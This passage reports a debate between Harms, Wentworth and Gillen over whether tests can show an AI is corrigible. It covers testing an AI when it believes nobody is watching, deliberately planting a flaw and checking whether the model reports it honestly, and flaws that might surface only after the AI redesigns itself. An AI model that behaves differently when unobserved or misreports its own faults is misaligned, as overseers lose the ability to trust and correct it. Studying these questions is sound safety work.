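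Harms replied with the example of a student learning algebra. A teacher can't see understanding directly, and a student who gets a few answers right might be cheating or relying on shortcuts. But the teacher can set harder questions, leave the room, and ask for an essay on the principles. Each test the student passes is some evidence of understanding. Developers could likewise test an AI when it believes nobody is watching, and they can examine its internal activity to some extent. Harms grants that such tests will be imperfect, but he thinks extremely careful people might still succeed, as engineers have in other fields.

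Wentworth answered that people who rely on indirect evidence like this usually misunderstand what they are measuring. They may be so wrong about how the evidence relates to what they care about that it is as likely to make their view less accurate as more accurate. In that case, he thinks, they would do better to ignore it. He believes fields with this problem make real progress only when something else corrects them, such as customers who can recognise a bad product.

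The algebra example only partly supports Harms. Teachers trust their tests because thousands of earlier students later used algebra in courses and jobs, where a lack of understanding soon shows. Nobody has a comparable record for tests of corrigibility, so developers don't know how often an AI that passes would later fail. But Wentworth's conclusion is too strong if developers can check their tests against known cases. They could give a model a specific flaw, train it to report its own faults, and count how often it reports the real flaw and how often it reports a plausible one it doesn't have. If it usually reported the real one, Wentworth would have less reason to dismiss such reports.

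A good result would not answer Gillen's objection. Developers can plant a flaw that is present when they run the test, but nobody yet knows how to plant one that will appear only after an AI has spent years examining and redesigning itself.
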